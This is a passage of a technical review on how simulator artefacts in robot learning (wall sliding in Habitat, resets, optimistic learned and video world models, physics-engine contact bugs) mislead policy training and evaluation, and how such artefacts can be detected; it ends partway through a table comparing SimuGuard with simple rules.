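Full returns give the same result here as with other false motion, so training strengthens whatever action came before the failure. If violent joint movements make failures more likely, a policy could learn to use them to escape a fall. No experiment described here has measured this effect, and its importance would depend on how often the simulation fails.

A reset can also corrupt a reward for progress. If a robot has drifted 3 m backwards and a reset returns it to its starting point, a script that compares its position before and after that step counts the reset as 3 m of forward movement.

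Since August 2024, users have been able to turn off the automatic reset, according to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2024). With the reset off, the invalid numbers remain, and the training script has to catch them. If it misses one, a single NaN in a batch can spread through the update to every weight in the network. That ruins the run, but developers will notice it, whereas a silent reset produces ordinary numbers and can go unnoticed throughout training.

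The usual reset at the end of an episode is different because the learning code receives an end-of-episode flag, though the last observation may still be lost. mjlab is a robot-learning framework based on MuJoCo. Its *Changelog* (2026) describes an option that returns this observation and raises an error if the program continues without a reset.

### Robots that slid along walls

The best-known comparison of false motion with real robots is *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020). It studied Habitat, a simulator in which robots navigate inside scanned buildings. When a robot in Habitat hit a wall, it slid along the surface. If it tried to drive 25 cm forward at 30° to the wall, it still moved 25 × cos 30° ≈ 22 cm along it. The real robot's bump sensors made it stop on contact.

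Sliding is common in simulators that borrow from video games because it makes movement smoother for a human player. Policies learned to use it to take shortcuts. Habitat also measured each step as the straight-line distance between the robot's old and new positions. If the robot slid around a corner, that line could pass through the wall, so the measured route could be shorter than the shortest possible one.

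Kadian and colleagues also cite an older case in which simulated evolution produced tall creatures that fell over and somersaulted instead of walking. A real tall creature would fall the same way, so the case is closer to a badly written reward than to a simulator artefact.

To find out whether Habitat's scores predicted real performance, they trained nine navigation models by reinforcement learning. Three used a depth camera, three a colour camera, and three estimated depth from colour images. For each type of input, they trained one model with sliding and exact movements, and two without sliding but with different amounts of random movement error. None of the models trained in the test room.

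Kadian and colleagues arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 m room, scanned each layout and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. Each model drove five routes per layout, three times each in the room and three times each in the replica. There were 405 real runs, which took about 40 hours, and 405 simulated ones. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal.

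### The correlation between simulated and real scores

Kadian and colleagues compared the two sets of scores with a standard correlation coefficient. If model i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all the models, the coefficient is

SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[ Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² ].

A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. A constant difference does not affect the coefficient, so it would still be 1 if every model scored 20 points higher in simulation than in reality. It therefore measures how useful a simulator is for identifying the better model, not how accurate its scores are.

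With the original settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded in nearly every simulated run, while their real success rates varied widely. Kadian and colleagues then kept the models and real results fixed and searched for better simulator settings, trying sliding on or off and 11 levels of random movement error.

| Measure | Original settings | Best settings |
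|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for success weighted by path length | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models ranked in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

Neither the original settings nor the best ones included movement error, so the whole improvement came from turning sliding off. In a separate test, removing 5% of the triangles from the scanned room left holes in the walls and obstacles and made the simulator less predictive, lowering the correlation by 23%.

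### What nine models can support

With only nine points, both correlations are very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first success correlation and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. The intervals overlap, but this comparison is rough because both correlations use the same real results. The models also shared one architecture and differed only in their inputs and training settings, so they varied less than nine independent designs would.

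Kadian and colleagues chose the best settings using the same nine models on which they reported the improvement, so some of that improvement could be luck. A fresh set of models would be a better test. But they chose from only 22 combinations, and they had a clear reason to expect an improvement because they had seen the robots slide.

The results provide less evidence about training. The table below shows the models' average scores, measured by success weighted by path length. "Homes" refers to a larger set of scanned buildings that Kadian and colleagues used only in simulation.

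| Training | Real room | Replica, sliding on | Replica, sliding off | Homes, sliding on | Homes, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding (3 models) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Without sliding (6 models) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

In the homes, the models trained with sliding lost nearly half their score when it was turned off, while the others lost about a quarter. This suggests that the models trained with sliding depended on it. But in the real room they did slightly better on average than the others, even though Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". The room was small and its obstacles were simple, so sliding may have mattered less there than in a furnished home.

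The training settings also differed in two ways, because every model trained without sliding had random movement errors. The study therefore shows that false motion can make simulated test scores misleading, but it does not isolate the effect of false motion on learning. Testing that effect directly would require training two sets of models that differ only in sliding and running both on the robot.

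### Later results with phone scans

In *EmbodiedSplat* (2025), Chhablani, Ye and colleagues used the same correlation to judge a cheaper way of scanning rooms. They recorded a university classroom, a lounge and two conference rooms with an iPhone, which took 20 to 30 minutes per scene. They rebuilt each scene with 3DGS, converted the result to a surface mesh and loaded it into Habitat. A robot then had to find where a given photograph had been taken.

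The correlation between simulated and real success was between 0.87 and 0.97. In the real rooms, policies that received extra training in the rebuilt rooms had a success rate 20 percentage points higher than a policy trained only on a large collection of real scans, and 40 points higher than one trained only on artificial buildings.

High correlations are therefore possible with scans from an ordinary phone. They are not directly comparable with Kadian and colleagues' figures, because the task was different and a run counted as successful if the robot stopped within 1 m of the goal, compared with 20 cm in Kadian and colleagues' study. The gain from extra training doesn't isolate the effect of artefacts, because the policies were trained in copies of the rooms where they were later tested and could have improved by learning the layout. Chhablani and colleagues found that a policy fitted closely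 to a single rebuilt scene worked reasonably well in the real one.

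## Learned simulators

Kadian and colleagues could stop Habitat's robots from sliding by changing one setting, because programmers had written the rule for sliding. A learned simulator computes motion with a neural network fitted to recordings, so it has no such rule to switch off. The network's predictions can be wrong wherever the recordings contain too few examples.

### Running a network on its own output

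A learned simulator predicts the next state from the current state and the policy's action:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(ŝₜ, aₜ).

Only the first state comes from a recording. After that, each prediction becomes the input for the next one. Researchers call such a run a rollout, and they call an episode made of these predictions an imagined episode.

*Robotic World Model* (2025) presents a simulator of this kind for legged robots. Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, examined the version for the four-legged robot ANYmal D in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*. The simulator's network reads the last 32 states and joint commands. Each state has 45 numbers describing the motion and tilt of the body and the angle, speed and torque of 12 joints. The network makes 50 predictions per second of walking, and each policy update uses runs of 100 steps, or 2 seconds.

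Small errors can grow along such a run. Suppose each prediction adds a new error ε, and the network multiplies any error already in its input by L. After n steps the error is

eₙ = ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

If ε is 0.1 mm, the error after 100 steps is 31 mm for L = 1.02, 10 mm for L = 1 and 4 mm for L = 0.98. After one step, the error is 0.1 mm in all three cases, so a one-step test can't distinguish these simulators.

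The value of L depends partly on how developers train the network. In teacher forcing, every prediction starts from true recorded states, so training never exposes the network to its own errors. The Robotic World Model instead trains on runs of eight of its own predictions. Singh compared the two methods on recorded episodes that were not used in training. Teacher forcing had a 10% lower error one step ahead, but its error was twice that of the other method at 100 steps and five times at 368 steps (7.4 seconds).

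Both simulators were less accurate than simply assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity. After 2 seconds, in which the robot travelled 1.5 m, that assumption gave a position error of 0.45 m, compared with 0.51 m for the better simulator and 0.84 m for the teacher-forced one.

Singh also measured how fast a tiny disturbance grows inside each simulator. Over 2 seconds, it grew about 3.4-fold in networks trained to predict one step ahead, but shrank to about 40% of its original size in those trained on eight-step runs. The network that the Robotic World Model's developers released, which learned from about 750 times as much data, doesn't fit this pattern, because it amplifies disturbances and still predicts well.

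### Why policies end up where the network is wrong

A neural network predicts an outcome for every state, including states unlike any in its training data. Its predictions for those unfamiliar states are guesses, some too pessimistic and some too optimistic. Policy training favours the optimistic ones, through the selection for simulator error described earlier. A learned simulator has many more errors to exploit than a physics engine with one faulty threshold, because even a slightly unusual movement may lead to a state that the recorded data doesn't cover.

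The problem can get worse as training continues, because the policy changes with every update but the recordings stay the same. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), an overview of video models, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits.

A learned simulator's errors may also be biased toward success. Developers mostly record robots that work and cars that arrive safely, so a network trained on these recordings has few examples of failure to learn from.

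### A recording without a fall

Singh audited the Robotic World Model, whose developers had released their code, one trained network and one recording. Singh rebuilt the network and checked that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code, so copying mistakes could not explain later differences. For testing, Singh built a physics model of the robot in MuJoCo, in which the developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

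The recording's 10,000 rows cover 200 seconds of a simulated robot trotting on flat ground, in ten episodes without a fall. The column meant to mark episode boundaries is zero throughout, so Singh found the boundaries from rows in which every joint speed and command is exactly zero, which happens only at a reset.

The training code cuts the recording into windows of 40 rows. In 352 of the 9,961 windows, the end of one episode is joined to the start of another, so the network trains on jumps that no robot could make. Networks trained with the joined windows did better in nine of 32 comparisons and worse in none, perhaps because a little disorder in the data makes a network less likely to memorise it. The joined windows could still spoil a test by carrying rows from a held-out episode into the training data.

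The lack of falls in the recorded data probably did more damage. A separate network predicts foot contacts and the end of the episode, and it learned only from examples of not falling. During policy training, the robot counts as having fallen only if this network predicts a fall.

Singh trained one policy in each of three rebuilt simulators and a fourth in the released network. In their own simulators, the first three earned returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, and the fourth earned 2.07. In the physics model, the first three fell in every episode, while the fourth fell in 10% of them. The rebuilt simulators had almost never predicted a fall. Even when Singh gave them the true motion leading up to a real fall, they predicted it in no more than 12% of cases.

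The failed policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy. Those of the policy trained in the released network were 1.9 times further.

These results fit the idea that policies exploit a simulator's errors, but they don't isolate the missing falls as the cause. The rebuilt simulators learned from far less data than the original and lacked its penalty for uncertain predictions. The released network also missed all eight real falls Singh tested it on, yet the policy trained in it could walk.

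### Better prediction without better walking

More data did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million steps in the physics model, including random motion and heavy noise, and trained new simulators from scratch. The best of them predicted the physics model more accurately than the released network at 1, 8 and 100 steps, though not at 368. But the developers' policy fell in 39% of imagined episodes inside that simulator, whereas it never fell inside the released network.

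Singh traced part of this failure to mistakes in training the new simulators. The training gave too little weight to body tilt and vertical speed and used only a tenth to a fifth of the data. The next experiment avoided these mistakes by starting from the released network and adjusting it slightly with data from the physics model.

All 18 adjusted copies predicted the physics model better than the original did at one and eight steps, but policies trained in 13 of them failed, including the three copies with the lowest one-step error. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates to the network were enough to stop it producing policies that walked.

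Accuracy over longer runs was not clearly a better predictor of walking. Only two of the 18 copies were more accurate than the original at 100 steps, and the rank correlation between 100-step accuracy and walking was 0.16 (95% interval −0.34 to 0.65). Running the developers' policy inside each simulator ranked them much better, with correlations of about 0.8, but this test requires a policy that already works and may mainly measure how far each copy had moved from the original.

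Singh does not settle on an explanation. One possibility is that measuring prediction error along recorded commands misses states that a policy visits while learning.

The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. All its data are simulated, and no policy ran on hardware. Training was short, so even the best policies in the main comparison fell in 31% to 45% of episodes. Every simulator that produced a walking policy was the released network or a close copy of it. A single author did the work with AI assistance, and no independent group has reproduced it.

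### Penalising disagreement

A follow-up to the Robotic World Model, called RWM-U, tries to keep the policy close to the data. It makes five predictions of each next state and lowers the reward when they disagree:

penalised reward = r − c × d,

where r is the original reward, d is the spread of the five predictions and c is a constant. Suppose the five predictions of the robot's speed are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 m/s. Their standard deviation is 0.06, so with c = 1 a reward of 1 falls to 0.94. In an unfamiliar state, the predictions might be 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 m/s. The average is the same, but the standard deviation is now 0.57 and the reward falls to 0.43.

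Singh found that the disagreement ranked errors well. At 100 steps, its rank correlation with the true error was 0.90. Part of this correlation arises because both errors and disagreement tend to grow along a run. With the run and the step number held fixed, the correlation was still 0.42.

The disagreement, d, was much too small as an estimate of the error. If d were a correct standard deviation, about 68% of true values would lie within one d of the prediction, but at 100 steps only 4.6% did. The released network may have been trained on this recording, so the figures could be worse on new data.

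The value of d was too small by a factor of 6.6 at one step and 31 at 100 steps. A developer could correct a constant error factor by making c larger, but here, if c is right for the first step, the penalty at step 100 is almost five times too weak.

The networks behind the five predictions share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The released code also feeds the average prediction back to all five, which removes much of the disagreement that would otherwise build up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

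A penalty that is too strong causes a different failure. In the simulator trained on 6 million steps, the five predictions disagreed so much that the policy could do better by ending the episode than by walking. Over 2,000 updates, the average imagined episode shrank from 228 steps to 1.

The penalty also can't detect an error that all the predictions share. If none of the networks was trained on falls, they may all predict that a toppling robot will stay upright.

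### Simulators that predict video

Researchers were working on learned simulators well before current video generators existed. Santana and Hotz published *Learning a Driving Simulator* in 2016, and Ha and Schmidhuber published *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* in 2018. A recurrent network carries a memory from step to step. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) cite both papers as background for their own simulator, which generates camera images.

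A video simulator takes recent images and a planned action, generates the next few images, and continues from those. Another network usually classifies the generated images as success or failure. If the video shows a cup in the gripper after a grasp that would have missed in reality, the policy receives a reward for the miss.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call the tendency to show success after an action that should fail "optimism bias". They suggest that a video model combines two sources of evidence:

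p(video | scene, action) ∝ p(video | scene) × p(action's effect on video | scene, action).

Suppose 19 of every 20 recordings of a scene end in success, and the action multiplies the odds of failure by 5. The odds of success are then 19 to 5, so the model still shows success 79% of the time.

Yang and colleagues measured the bias by altering successful actions in one of six ways, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early, while keeping the starting image the same. They found the bias in all 12 model configurations they tested. Realistic images were a poor guide to whether a model followed the action, and larger models were not reliably better. Other AI models graded most of the videos, after the researchers compared such grades with 16,704 human judgements. The study measured the false successes but did not train policies to see how they affect learning.

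### Crashes missing from the video

Driving simulators have a similar bias. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing video models, Vista and GEM, on 100 recordings of real crashes. Each model received one image from half a second before impact and the path the car actually took. Vista showed a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. Most often, the car in the generated video deviated from the given path, for example by braking. In other videos, the vehicle ahead kept pace with the car or disappeared.

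In the earlier example of a car behind a cyclist, waiting was the better choice only if the simulator registered more than about 43% of collisions. If it registered only 9% or 12%, a policy would learn to hit the cyclist.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* addresses this bias by training a new model on 6,194 crash clips as well as ordinary driving, with extra weight on the parts of the image that contain other road users. The model showed a collision in 86% of the 100 test cases. It also showed a collision in 8% of 50 similar clips without a crash, where the older models did so in 2%. Its training included clips from the same collection as the test crashes, so familiar footage may explain some of its advantage. The low rate of false collisions suggests that it did not simply learn to add a crash to every clip of this kind.

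The new model was also used to choose between two planned paths. In six trials with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, it selected braking at every decision point once the dummy had started to cross, while Vista did so at 30%. Before then, it selected braking unnecessarily in 10% of cases and Vista in none. These experiments did not train a policy.

Failures also matter for simulators of robot arms. *ProWorld* (2026) includes failed actions in its training data so that its simulator does not overestimate how well policies perform. Across three policies and four tasks, simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.95. This is also evidence about testing policies rather than training them.

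### Limiting invented successes during training

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a video simulator to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models first learned from demonstrations and then practised in the simulator, where a small network gave a reward of 1 when a generated image appeared to show success.

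Jiang and colleagues tested the policies in LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks that runs in a physics simulator. During training, the success rate in the video simulator could keep rising while the success rate in LIBERO lagged behind. False successes in the video simulator would produce such a gap, although the gap does not show how many there were.

They used three measures to limit the problem:

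- The video model always sees the first real image as well as its own recent ones, and it trains on slightly noisy images so that it can tolerate its own errors.
- Some imagined episodes start from real images taken shortly before the policy tends to fail, so the simulator has fewer steps in which to drift.
- Midway through training, the improved policy collects new recordings in the tested environment, and the developers use them to update the simulator.

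After the update, the two success rates moved closer together. Jiang and colleagues also removed the second and third measures one at a time and compared average success on two groups of tasks.

| Training | Success in LIBERO |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 50.0% |
| All three measures | 82.5% |
| No starts near failures | 79.7% |
| No recordings from the improved policy, same amount of data | 77.5% |

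Each measure added only a few points, and most of the gain remained without either one. For the first measure, the paper reports only the effect on image quality. Without the fixed first image, objects drifted or disappeared in long runs.

Other projects keep imagined episodes short or close to the data. *WoVR+* (2026) divides long tasks into stages and starts practice at the beginning of each stage. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) limits imagined drives to 3 seconds and then continues training in CARLA. *DreamerAD* (2026) lets its driving policy try only physically plausible paths. *HaWMPO* (2026) scores how likely each imagined episode is to be false and uses the score in training.

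### What worked on real machines

Policies trained in learned simulators can work on real robots despite these errors. Jiang and colleagues tested two robot arms on three tasks each, with 30 trials per task. WMPO, an earlier method, also trains in a video simulator but without these measures.

| Robot arm | Demonstrations only | WMPO | *WoVR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Emika Panda | 51% | 64% | 80% |
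| AgileX Piper | 16% | 19% | 29% |

On the Franka arm, successes rose from 46 with demonstrations alone to 72, an increase too large to attribute to chance. On the less precise Piper arm, the lead over WMPO was 26 successes to 17, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

*WoVR+* reports that the success rate on a four-stage phone-packaging task rose from 30% to 75%. In *World4RL* (2025), policies refined in a learned simulator succeeded in 93.3% of trials across six real tasks. Each task had 20 trials, all from the same starting position, so the result is little evidence of how the policies would handle unfamiliar arrangements. *Robotic World Model* also ran its policies on two physical robots, ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1.

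Two differences may explain why these projects succeeded and Singh's simulators failed. The robot arms started with policies that already worked some of the time. The simulators' training data also included attempts by imperfect policies, and a third of the recordings for *World4RL* came from random actions, so the data was much more likely to include failures. No experiment here varies these factors one at a time on a real robot.

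The most widely used example trains the policy by imitation instead of rewards, so the policy can't be rewarded for a false success in the simulation. Goff and colleagues at comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance system openpilot, use a simulator that generates the road ahead as the policy steers. A second output of the same network supplies the steering that the policy should imitate. The network also receives images from a few seconds later in the recorded drive, so it can supply steering that returns the car to the human driver's route.

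The policy kept to its lane in all 24 tests in a separate driving simulator, while a policy trained only on recordings did so in 5. On real roads, 500 users made about 40,000 trips with it over roughly two months, and it was active for 52% of the distance. This is good evidence that the policy was useful, but not that it was safe on its own, because a human supervised it and conventional cruise control handled the speed.

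Goff and colleagues trained another policy in a simulator that shifts recorded images to new viewpoints. The images become more distorted as the car moves away from the recorded route. The researchers report that a policy can use these distortions to work out how to steer, but they do not measure this effect. To discourage such shortcuts, they added noise that limits how much image information reaches the steering network. The policy then passed all 24 lane tests and also worked on real roads.

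## Detecting artefacts

Most remedies need someone to identify the bad data first, although Goff and colleagues discouraged their policy from using image distortions without having to find the distorted images. The easiest checks use numbers the simulator already has and can run at every step, while the hardest need a second simulator or a real robot. The state and sensor checks below are based on the faults described in earlier sections, and most of their thresholds are untested examples.

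### Checks on the simulator's own state

A script can search every position, velocity, reward and observation for undefined (NaN) or infinite numbers. Because comparisons with NaN are always false, a height test should be written as "flag unless the height is at least 0.3 m", not "flag if the height is below 0.3 m". A limit on plausible values gives an earlier warning. In the example of a contact that doubles a body's speed every substep, a body starting at 1 m/s passes 50 m/s after 6 substeps but takes 128 to reach infinity. Neither test catches wrong values that look ordinary, such as the default pose after a silent MuJoCo reset. The script should therefore also check that the simulation clock never runs backwards.

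A check for overlaps uses the physics engine's contact report, which lists the depth of each one. In the stress test by Zhou and colleagues, PhysX pushed the can out at a median speed of 0.13 m/s when the overlap was under 10 mm, and at 9.4 m/s when it was deeper. A limit of 10 mm would work for that can and basket, but other objects and engine settings need other limits.

Comparing an overlap's depth with the bodies' movement helps detect artefacts, because two bodies that moved 1 mm closer in a substep can't have gained 20 mm of overlap. Zhou and colleagues sorted suspicious contacts this way on RoboDojo, a set of robot-arm tasks. A reviewer confirmed an artefact in 15 of 18 cases where the overlap had grown over 2 mm more than the movement allowed, but in only 8 of 62 where the overlap was shallower than 3 mm. The comparison misses artefacts in which the overlap really happened but the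 engine corrected it too abruptly.

Developers can check starting positions once, before training begins. In LIBERO, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states place objects inside the floor or a table, up to 38 mm deep. MuJoCo pushes these objects out at up to 1.8 m/s, but they come to rest before the policy acts. A policy tested from these states did no worse than from the others. A training script that let the policy act immediately would expose the policy to this motion.

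A script can check whether a camera is inside a body by reusing the renderer's test of which side of a surface the camera is on. For a closed convex body, the camera is inside if it is on the inner side of every face. The test misses a camera that is outside but closer to the wall than its near plane. With a square 90° image and a near plane at 10 cm, the corners of the near plane are 17.3 cm from the camera, so a script can flag any surface within that distance. The inside test is unreliable for scanned buildings, because a mesh with cracks has no clear inside.

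The age of a frame is the current simulation time minus the time when the renderer drew it. A camera that takes 10 images per second should never deliver an image older than 100 ms plus any delay the developer added on purpose. The script should also compare episode numbers, since the clock may restart at zero after a reset. These checks miss ghosts of earlier frames, and they fail if the program timestamps images when it delivers them instead of when the renderer draws them. Moving a brightly coloured object and counting the steps until it appears in the image would reveal the true delay. A frozen camera is easier to detect, because successive images are identical even though the camera has moved.

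In a scene rebuilt from recordings, a script can measure how far the simulated camera is from the nearest recorded one and how much their viewing directions differ. RAD sets similar limits of 2 m and 40°, but measures them from the human driver's route. Comparing only the cameras misses a van that turns and shows a side no camera recorded, so the script would have to repeat the comparison for each vehicle. If the recording shows a van only from within 20° of directly behind, a side view at 90° is 70° from the nearest recorded view.

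### Comparing sensors with each other and with geometry

Some faults produce values that are plausible individually but inconsistent with each other. For example, Isaac Lab can return outdated link positions after a reset. A script would catch this error if it calculated the position of the robot's hand from the joint angles and compared the result with the reported position. It would miss the error if the joint angles were equally out of date.

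Another script can divide the change in an object's position by the length of the substep and compare the result with the velocity reading. This catches engines that push overlapping bodies apart but discard the resulting speed. If the engine keeps that speed, the two values agree, and the script has to check a physical quantity such as energy instead. The can that PhysX threw out of the basket gained 2.4 joules with no robot link touching it, about 24 times the energy needed to lift the 10 g can by a metre.

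Energy is easiest to check in a scene without motors, where nothing should move much faster than it would after falling from the highest starting point. Zhou and colleagues ran 13 difficult contact scenes of this kind in three simulators and counted an error if any body exceeded 1.5 times that speed. MuJoCo had no errors, and neither did Rigid IPC, which guarantees that no step ends with bodies overlapping. PhysX had one error, in which a heavy cube landed on a light cube, which shot away at 63 m/s, 4.7 times the free-fall speed. Energy checks don't detect slow false motion, such as a robot sliding along a wall.

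A script can check a camera by tracing a few rays through the scene and comparing their distances with the depth image. When the camera is inside the van, the depth image shows the road beyond, but a ray caster that tests both sides of each surface hits the inside of the van's front at 4.7 m.

Two calculations within one engine can also give conflicting results. In a LIBERO task, MuJoCo calculated that a mug overlapped part of a microwave by 243 mm, while its distance function gave 1.4 mm. The mug shot out of the gripper and the attempt failed.

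All these comparisons depend on the two sources failing independently, which the learned simulator's five predictions did not.

### Detectors that look only at images

Game developers have worked for years on finding visual faults automatically, because testers can't watch every hour of play. For *Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Detect Rendered Glitches in Video Games* (2020), Ling, Tollmar and Gisslén created faulty images and trained networks to recognise them. The networks needed only a picture from the game, not access to its internal state.

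Newer detectors also use time. Rifaat, Morosov and Zaman (2026), in *Multi-Label Perceptual Bug Detection in Video Games using Deep Learning*, recorded 11 people playing three open-source games while a program inserted up to three kinds of fault at once. The five kinds included damaged textures, holes in the scene's boundary, and surfaces that flicker because they lie at almost the same depth. The network learned from two-second clips and reached an F1 score of 86%. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of faults found:

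F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The test clips came from the same three games as the training clips, so the score may not carry over to another simulator.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, need no training on faults but do worse. *RefGlitch-Bench* (Yu, Wiens and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 1,000 frames from a shooting game, half with an inserted fault. GPT-5 found 34% of the faults from a single frame, and 64% when it also received a hand-picked clean frame from a similar moment. About 87% of its flags were correct in both cases. Newer models may do better.

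The results were less useful without hand-picked frames. On 1,000 frames from real gameplay videos, an automatic method compared each frame with the most recent one it had classified as clean. It found 91% of the faulty frames but also flagged 71% of the clean ones. A third of the frames it used as clean references contained a fault.

Half of those test frames were faulty. If only 2% of a robot's training images were, the same error rates would give

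0.02 × 0.91 / (0.02 × 0.91 + 0.98 × 0.71) ≈ 2.5%,

so about 39 of every 40 flags would be false, and a filter would throw away most of the good data.

An industrial trial had better precision. Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, applied a small model to 19,738 frames from 41 hours of automated game tests, and half of its flags were correct. But in a sample of its detections, 47% were error messages printed on the screen, and only 3% concerned physics or collisions. A second model that reviewed the flags, together with similar past bug reports, raised precision to at most 57% and doubled the cost. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (2026) tests whether models can describe each fault and identify when it occurs, and reports that this is very difficult for current models.

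Unlike a recorded game, a robot simulator can render the same moment again with a closer near clipping plane, both sides of each surface visible, or more rendering passes. Developers could therefore produce a matching comparison image instead of searching for one. Any large difference between the two images would point to the setting that changed.

Image detectors can miss faults in training data when the faulty image looks normal. Examples include an image of clear road after a crash, a stale frame, and a sharp but invented gap between two parked vans. Detecting these faults requires information about where the camera is and what should be in front of it.

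### SimuGuard's three stages

Zhou and colleagues found the thrown can with SimuGuard, a tool they built to audit robot benchmarks. It attaches to a benchmark's test program and records the motor commands, the position and velocity of every body, and all contacts at each physics substep. It looks for motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot nor gravity can explain. It detects this motion in three stages, using the same thresholds for every task.

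1. The object must have touched another body within the last 40 ms, be moving faster than 0.5 m/s, and have changed its velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one 4 ms substep. Gravity alone adds only 0.04 m/s in that time. Within the next 240 ms, the object must also travel at least 4 cm and either fly freely for 16 ms or stay in violent contact with its container.
2. SimuGuard compares the object's peak speed in the 0.1 seconds after the event with √(2gh), the speed it would gain by falling from height h, where h is how far it dropped. It keeps the event only if the ratio is above 1.5. An object that fell 20 cm would need more than 3 m/s.
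3. SimuGuard finds any body that touched both the object and the robot in the 40 ms before the event. It drops the event if the object moved less than 1.5 times as fast as the fastest of these bodies. This excludes a piece of bread in a basket that the robot shoves across the floor.

The second stage matters most when robots drop things. In a task where robots put bottles in a dustbin, it removed all 20 events the first stage had flagged. On 60 episodes from six other tasks, it raised agreement with human judges from 39 to 58.

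The thresholds miss artefacts that don't throw an object. On RoboLab, another benchmark, some objects stuck to an open gripper. Zhou and colleagues added a rule that flags an episode if an object touches only the fingers half a second after the gripper opens and then moves at least 10 cm with them. It flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. In a check of 20, half showed an object that stuck to the gripper or passed through it.

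### Exact replay and reruns with one change

A flag shows that an object moved strangely, but the attempt might have failed even without that movement. To check, SimuGuard repeats the episode exactly and then repeats it with one setting changed.

An episode restarted midway from a saved state drifts from the original by millimetres or centimetres, because PhysX keeps hidden data about contacts that the saved state doesn't include. To repeat an episode exactly, SimuGuard instead rebuilds the scene and applies the recorded motor commands from the first substep. It must also restore anything the benchmark's own code changed along the way. In one check, all 96 failed episodes replayed this way matched their recordings in every stored number.

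In a rerun, the change takes effect 0.1 seconds before the first artefact. Zhou and colleagues compared four changes on the can task, where LingBot-VA had 21 failures with an artefact.

| Setting changed | Failures that became successes, out of 21 | Can's median peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from each surface at which the engine starts to compute contact, 1 mm instead of 10 mm | 19 | 0.9 m/s |
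| Separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 18 | 1.4 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 | 3.7 m/s |
| More rounds of contact calculation per substep | 12 | 11.2 m/s |

The last two changes turned many failures into successes even though the can still flew out, so a changed outcome alone doesn't identify the cause. Timing also matters, because when the changes applied from the start of the episode, each also turned a failure with no artefact into a success. Small differences in the physics had altered everything that followed.

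For the corrected score, Zhou and colleagues made a narrower change, limiting only the thrown object's separation speed for 0.3 seconds. On the five container tasks, this turned 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 failures with an artefact into successes, but also 10 of its 19 successes with an artefact into failures. An artefact can produce a success because a can that flies out sometimes lands back in the basket. The same limit changed no outcomes in 133 episodes without an artefact.

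### Tracing the fault to one number

The recordings showed the can and the basket wall apart in one substep and deeply overlapping in the next, although the can had moved less than 1 mm. Zhou and colleagues then ran PhysX's contact code by itself on the recorded positions and got the same false overlap.

To find the closest points of two shapes, the code works with small triangles. It treats a triangle with corners a, b and c as a mere line if

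|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³,

with lengths in metres. For a right-angled triangle with two equal short sides, that means sides under 18.6 mm. The thin pieces of a basket wall produce such triangles, so the search stops early with the wrong points. The engine can then measure from the far side of the wall and report the gap plus the wall's thickness as an overlap. In the episode with the 22 m/s can, two pieces 21 mm apart counted as overlapping by 27.5 mm.

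A later version of PhysX uses 2⁻⁴⁶, which lowers the limit from 18.6 mm to about 0.35 mm. With only this number changed, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the five tasks, compared with 89 before, and episodes with an artefact fell from 12 to none. Its score on 39 other tasks barely changed, with 719 successes out of 780 compared with 721 before.

The rise from 89 to 98 is less certain than the disappearance of the artefacts. Of the 83 scenes scored with both versions, 8 succeeded only with the new number and 2 only with the old one. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine. A second policy, HyVLA, provides stronger evidence, succeeding in 196 of 200 further episodes with the new number and 179 of 200 with the old.

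### How often the flags are right

On the can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible, a precision of 92.5%. They judged none of 20 difficult unflagged clips implausible. Precision was much lower on two other benchmarks. One of the researchers checked 200 flagged episodes from them and found that, after weighting by event type, 26% of the flags on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo were real. Many false flags came from a shelf rack sliding on a table or from fruit that overlapped its plate at the start of the episode.

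Zhou and colleagues also compared SimuGuard with three simple rules on RoboLab, each set to flag 15.9% of episodes.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SimuGuard | 26% | 84% |
| Highest speed | 20% | 65% |
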